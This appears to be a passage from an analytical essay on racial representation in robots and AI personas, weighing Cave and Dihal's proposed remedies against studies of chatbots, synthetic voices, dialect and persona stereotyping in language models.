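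Lionel Obadia, an anthropologist at the University of Lyon 2, doubts that the experiments' results would apply outside the lab. He has watched people interact with real robots in Europe and Asia, and race has not come up as a significant factor. He also objects to generalising from American participants and American ideas about race.

The point about America is strong, because Bartneck, Addison and He all tested Americans, and Sparrow himself says that racial categories vary from place to place. Obadia's fieldwork is harder to weigh. It suggests that race isn't on people's minds when they meet a robot, but if Sparrow's count is any guide, most of the robots people meet are white, and people who meet only white robots have little chance to treat them differently by colour. The fieldwork therefore doesn't show how people would react if a hotel introduced a brown robot.

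Even the experts read Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, very differently. It is mostly white, with a black head and large black panels. When Tesla presented the concept in 2021, the digital ethics expert Davi Ottenheimer saw blackface and the fantasy of a controllable Black servant. Sparrow reads the design as White and suspects Tesla added the black parts to make it easier to defend. Obadia thinks the emphasis on race is distorting how people see the robot's colours.

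Ottenheimer and Sparrow criticize the same machine, Optimus, for opposite halves of the dilemma. By Sparrow's own standard, neither expert's reading settles whether Optimus has a race. It has one only if most people who meet it respond as if it did, and if they are as divided as the two critics, it may not have one. Bartneck, whose experiments did much to start this discussion, now warns against sensationalism: "Nobody cares about the color of your washing machine."

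### If people see race only sometimes

The two halves of the dilemma don't need equally strong evidence. A designer who gives a robot butler brown skin and a human face can expect at least some people to see a brown servant. That is enough to make the design a bad idea, even if others see only a machine.

The charge of exclusion needs more support, because if most people see white casing as plastic, a white robot doesn't represent White people and so doesn't leave anyone else out. Designers could then choose white fairly safely, and there would be no real dilemma. Cave and Dihal could reply that Whiteness usually goes unnoticed, so people may treat a robot as White without thinking of it that way. That is possible, so measuring behaviour would be more useful here than asking people about race. Addison and colleagues suggested repeating the shooting game with robots in true white, true black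 and colours such as green. If players treated a plain white Nao like a light-skinned one and unlike a green one, that would support Sparrow's interpretation of his count.

There is much less doubt about the race of realistic androids. People can see that Sophia has a White woman's face and Bina48 a Black woman's without having to interpret the colour of a casing. The dilemma is therefore more serious for a company that wants its robot receptionist to pass for a person than for one selling a plastic machine with a visor. It is just as serious for a director casting an android maid, because any actor will bring a race to the part.

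## Do the three proposed ways out work, and how has the paper been used?

In *Race and AI*, Cave and Dihal suggest three ways out of the dilemma. Designers can avoid giving machines a race, or avoid making them human-like at all. Writers can create machines of colour whose stories expose the stereotype of the servant. Film-makers can cast people of colour as the powerful, intelligent or benevolent machines that White actors usually play. Cave and Dihal discuss these proposals in less than a page and don't test any of them, but other researchers have built chatbots and voices that can serve as rough tests.

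### Machines without a race

The first way out is Sparrow's suggestion to make robots blue, green or some other colour that people don't associate with a race. He isn't sure this would work, because the old link between robots and slavery may lead people to see any humanoid servant that isn't white as Black or Brown. A machine that looks nothing like a human would be safer, but roboticists have reasons to use the human shape, since homes and workplaces fit human bodies and a human-like machine can communicate through non-verbal cues.

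Many Americans preferred silver or teal robots in the 2026 colour experiments, so customers might not miss skin tones much. Cave and Dihal object that human likeness helps people trust a machine, and that a shared race can help too. They rely on a study by Liao, He and He (2020), *Racial mirroring effects on human-agent interaction in psychotherapeutic conversations*. The researchers randomly assigned 212 people to a therapy chatbot of their own race, one of another race, or a control group. Sharing the chatbot's race affected how close people felt to it and whether they wanted to continue. According to Cave and Dihal, the effects were positive and strongest among Black participants.

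Cave and Dihal describe mirroring as letting users select an avatar of their own race, but Liao and colleagues assigned the avatars. This makes the result more convincing, because people who would choose a same-race avatar may already like the idea. But the experiment didn't test what happens when users choose for themselves.

The comparison that matters most here is between a chatbot of the user's own race and one with no race. Liao (2021), in *Design and Evaluation of a Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support*, reports a larger experiment with about 400 people, eight human personas and one neutral, robot-like persona. The average ratings were:

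| Measure | Same race | Different race | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alliance with the chatbot | 3.49 | 3.36 | 3.44 |
| Closeness | 3.47 | 3.26 | 3.19 |
| Expected future relationship | 3.42 | 3.32 | 3.42 |

The same-race chatbot did significantly better than the different-race one on the first two measures, but not significantly better than the control on any measure. If the control group talked to the robot-like persona, as seems likely, this is a problem for Cave and Dihal's objection. It suggests that a persona of another race makes a chatbot do worse, but not that a persona of the user's own race is better than a robot. However, the estimate of closeness was less precise for the control group, so the experiment could have missed a real difference.

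The more human-like participants found the chatbot, the closer they felt to it, but the less comfortable they were telling it about personal problems, and users of a therapy chatbot need to feel both close and comfortable. The interviews also cast some doubt on the idea that users want a chatbot of their own race. An Asian man whom Liao calls Chai felt connected to Darnell, a Black persona, because both belonged to a minority.

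The first way out holds up fairly well against the objection. A company can give every user the same robot-like persona without giving anyone a persona of the wrong race, whereas mirroring requires it to offer several personas and match them to users.

### Exposing the stereotype or changing the part

Cave and Dihal's example of the second way out is Maeve, an android played by Thandiwe Newton in the series *Westworld*. The White owners of a theme park made her the madam of a brothel, but she breaks out of this role and leads the park's androids to freedom.

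Park had already praised *Westworld* for this. Viewers can see that the theme park's designers created the Black madam, the Japanese geisha and the Hispanic bandit for paying guests, so the series draws attention to the people who want these stereotypes. *Humans* does something similar with an Asian nanny and a Black gardener.

The drawback of this kind of criticism is that a series has to show a stereotype before it can expose it. It may also repeat one stereotype while exposing another. Park lists Maeve among the few female AIs with power over humanity's fate, and observes that such characters nearly always hold that power as seductresses.

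For the third way out, Cave and Dihal point to *Outside the Wire* (2021), in which the Black actor Anthony Mackie plays an android soldier they describe as smart and morally complex. This approach only requires film-makers to give a Black actor the kind of part that usually goes to a White one, so they don't need to stage a stereotype.

James Earl Jones, a Black actor, voices Darth Vader in *Star Wars*. In response to the 2020 article, Park warned that putting a Black voice on the dark side of the Force leaves the story's White, imperial frame in place. Cave and Dihal had criticised the producers of *Futurama* for casting a White actor as the voice of Bender, a robot built in Tijuana. Park replied that Bender is a chain-smoking, alcoholic gambler, so a Mexican actor would still be playing a stereotype of working-class Mexican men.

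Bender isn't a good argument against the third way out, since Cave and Dihal want to change the part as well as the actor. Vader is harder to dismiss. He is a cyborg rather than an AI, but a film could easily have an android just like him. Cave and Dihal ask for machines that are "powerful, intelligent or benevolent", and Vader shows that power and intelligence aren't enough if the character is simply evil. Moral complexity may therefore be the most important thing about Mackie's soldier.

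### What can a company copy?

The second way out is of little use to the engineers for whom Sparrow first described the dilemma. Maeve's story works because she stops obeying, but a company couldn't sell a household robot that did the same.

The third way out is more promising because some products have authority over the people they serve. A student follows a tutor's instructions, and a patient may take a therapist's advice. Making such a machine look like a person of colour doesn't obviously repeat an image of servitude, even though the machine works for its owner.

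Some evidence suggests that customers would accept this. According to Gies College of Business' *Gies research reveals AI chatbots influence racial stereotypes* (2023), people who negotiated with chatbots rated those with Black avatars as more competent and human than those with Asian or White ones. GW Today's *In Interactions with AI, Does Race Matter?* (2023), which seems to describe the same research, adds that they were also more satisfied. A negotiator is a good test case because its job isn't to obey the customer. But Gies College of Business also reports that people's perceptions of chatbots differed from their racial biases toward people. Cave and Dihal hope for better attitudes toward Black people, and liking a Black chatbot may not produce them.

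### A Black voice that most listeners heard as White

IBM tried something close to the third way out. *Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* (Pinhanez, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes a text-to-speech system designed to sound like an educated, professional African American woman. Seventeen African American IT workers in three focus groups helped choose the voice actress. They worried about exaggeration, and one asked the team to "give us representation, but don't give us too much representation".

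The team then played short customer-service sentences to 300 Americans recruited online and asked what race the speaker was. Listeners said the Black voice was White 62% of the time and Black 27%. For a comparison voice made from a White woman's recordings, the figures were 85% and 2%. In a second test, 270 people matched the voices to one of six faces, two each of Black, White and Asian women. They chose a Black face for the Black voice 36% of the time, barely more than the third expected by chance.

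Ten African American employees, by contrast, all recognised the voice as Black. They suggested that the other listeners had expected slang and bad grammar. Pinhanez and colleagues think this is the most likely explanation, though they call for more research.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The ten employees had taken part in the earlier focus groups, so they knew what the voice was supposed to be before they heard it. The synthetic voice may also have sounded less African American than the actress. To improve its quality, the developers added 60 hours of speech from four people who weren't African American to her 5.5 hours, and one employee thought they had taken "a little bit of her Black away". Playing the actress's own recordings to the online listeners would have helped to separate their stereotypes from the flaws of the synthetic voice, but the team didn't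 try this.

The two tests also disagree on individual sentences. Listeners called one sentence Black 84% of the time, but only 29% of those matching it to a face picked a Black one. For another sentence, the figures were 15% and 94%. The tests may therefore not measure the same thing.

Still, the experiment reveals a difficulty that Cave and Dihal don't discuss. A machine of colour can only break a stereotype if people notice its race. Audiences can see that Mackie is Black, but a competent Black voice won't challenge the stereotype for a listener who thinks the voice is White. The developers could make the voice easier to recognise as Black by adding slang, but that would bring back the stereotype they wanted to avoid.

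One of the ten employees thought it was enough for Black listeners to recognise the voice. That would help represent Black users, but it wouldn't change what everyone else expects. Pinhanez and colleagues suggest not relying on a single feature to convey race. For example, a company could show a Black face alongside the professional voice, so the voice wouldn't need slang.

### Dialect and caricature

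Written chatbots have no voice or face, so designers often use dialect to convey race. Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, tested this use of dialect with 498 speakers of African American English. Participants answered difficult questions about short videos, such as what colour a woman's watch was, and could accept suggestions from a chatbot. One chatbot used African American English and the other standard American English.

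Participants preferred the standard version, trusted it more and found it less frustrating. The difference in trust was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, while the difference in preference was larger. Some participants enjoyed the dialect, and one said the answers felt "more like me talking". Others thought it sounded like a joke or mocked Black culture.

These participants' responses don't show that they wanted a White chatbot. Many Black people speak standard English at work, and the IBM focus groups wanted a voice that did the same. The chatbot's replies were also stock phrases that GPT-4 had translated into dialect, and chatty language is odd in a quiz about details in a video.

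In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) asked speakers of African American English to judge chatbots in 100 prepared dialogues about subjects such as healthcare and shopping. Chatbots that wrote in dialect often did worse than those that wrote in standard English, but when the chatbots spoke, participants favoured an African American voice with a little dialect. One possible reason is that writing can only convey an accent through unusual spelling. The chatbots with the strongest dialect averaged more than three pronunciation changes per turn, and spelling these out can easily look like mockery.

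A company can also convey race through a character's life story. In 2023 Meta introduced AI profiles on Instagram and Facebook, including Liv, a "proud Black queer momma of two". Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) recount in *Stereotypically Yours* that Liv talked about celebrating Juneteenth and Kwanzaa and about her mother's fried chicken and collard greens. When the profiles went viral in 2025, critics called Liv a caricature of Black culture, and Meta shut the profiles down.

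A machine can avoid the image of servitude and still be a stereotype, as Liv was. Meta presented Liv as a mother with a family and traditions, not as a servant in any obvious sense, and many real Black women could describe themselves in similar terms. But Meta had built the character almost entirely out of things people associate with Black Americans.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether language models add stereotypes without being asked. They told three small models, GPT-5-nano, Ministral-14B and Qwen 3.5-9B, to answer as a person of a given race, gender, age and income. The models then completed two psychological questionnaires, one on aggression and one on submissive behaviour.

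All three models made Asian men more submissive than otherwise identical White men, by 5.9 points for GPT-5-nano, 11.8 for Ministral and 5.0 for Qwen on a scale from 16 to 80. Ministral and Qwen also made Black, Hispanic and Indigenous men more aggressive than White men, but GPT-5-nano showed no reliable difference in aggression.

This is a practical obstacle to the third way out. A developer who wants a confident Asian tutor can't just write "Asian man" in the instructions, because the model may make him meek. The developer would have to ask for confidence explicitly and check the result. The extent of the problem is less clear, since models may behave differently in conversation than on a questionnaire, and larger models may also behave differently.

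The models also differed most on White characters. Their average aggression scores for a White persona differed by 20.6 points, compared with 5.0 for an Indigenous one and 6.1 for a Black or Hispanic one. Most of the gap comes from Ministral, whose White characters were unusually mild. It doesn't show that any one model offers White characters a wider range, so it gives little support to Cave and Dihal's claim that only White machines get a full range of parts.

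Wang and colleagues then interviewed 12 people who used AI companions. Participants chose a companion's race and gender and talked to two versions of it. One brought up its race, with lines such as "Growing up as an Asian woman, I've learned to balance gratitude with boundaries". The other had instructions not to claim any race. Only one participant preferred the version that brought up its race, and the vast majority preferred the other.

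This result doesn't show that participants preferred a machine without a race, because throughout the conversation the screen displayed the race they had chosen. Some even thought the second version was better at playing that race. They may have liked a companion that had a race but didn't keep talking about it, much as the IBM focus group had asked for representation without too much of it. Twelve participants are too few to settle the matter, and one of them was disappointed that the second version didn't attempt cultural alignment.

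### The labour behind the machine

Cave and Dihal end *Race and AI* by admitting that diversity is "only scratching the surface", in reply to Park's criticism of their earlier idea of a White utopia served by White machines.

Park doubted that a White robot could give its owner a clear conscience. Citing Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler's study of how Amazon's Alexa is produced, Park argued that these machines increase the need for dirty, badly paid work, and making them White doesn't change who does that work.

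Cave and Dihal agree, writing that white owners may feel less guilty but people of colour still make the machines, "just offshore and out of sight". They want film-makers to stop presenting AI as an independent humanoid built by a lone genius and to show the resources, labour and data behind it. Their example is Alex Rivera's film *Sleep Dealer* (2008), in which Mexican workers operate robots in the United States from their hometowns. Americans see the robots and benefit from the work, but never see the people operating them.

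This reply concedes Park's point, and it also limits what the three ways out can achieve. A teal robot, or one that looks like Anthony Mackie, may depend on the same workers as a white one. In *Sleep Dealer*, changing the colour of the machines would not help the people operating them. A film can make viewers aware of such workers, but companies and governments would have to provide better pay and conditions.

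### Who has used the paper?

In May 2022, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published Connor Wright's summary of *Race and AI*. Wright agreed "wholeheartedly" that people should think of AI in terms of labour, and he recommended Crawford and Joler's study of Alexa. But he got an important point wrong when he wrote that White people remain guilty because non-White AI is still exploited. Cave and Dihal were writing about the exploitation of human beings.

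Researchers working on the same problem don't always use the paper. Pinhanez and colleagues describe a very similar dilemma, in which developers can either use negative stereotypes to make a Black voice recognisable or avoid them and risk leaving Black people out. They cite Cave and Dihal's 2020 article, *The Whiteness of AI*, as background on AI's Whiteness and the harm it may do, but not the 2021 paper.

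Wang and colleagues also cite only the 2020 article, for the claim that people imagine AI as White by default. They use it to interpret the models' disagreement about White characters, although the 2021 commentary's distinction between variety and diversity is closer to that finding. These two examples show that the commentary's central problem can reappear in research that draws only on the better-known article, but they are too few to establish how often other scholars cite the commentary.
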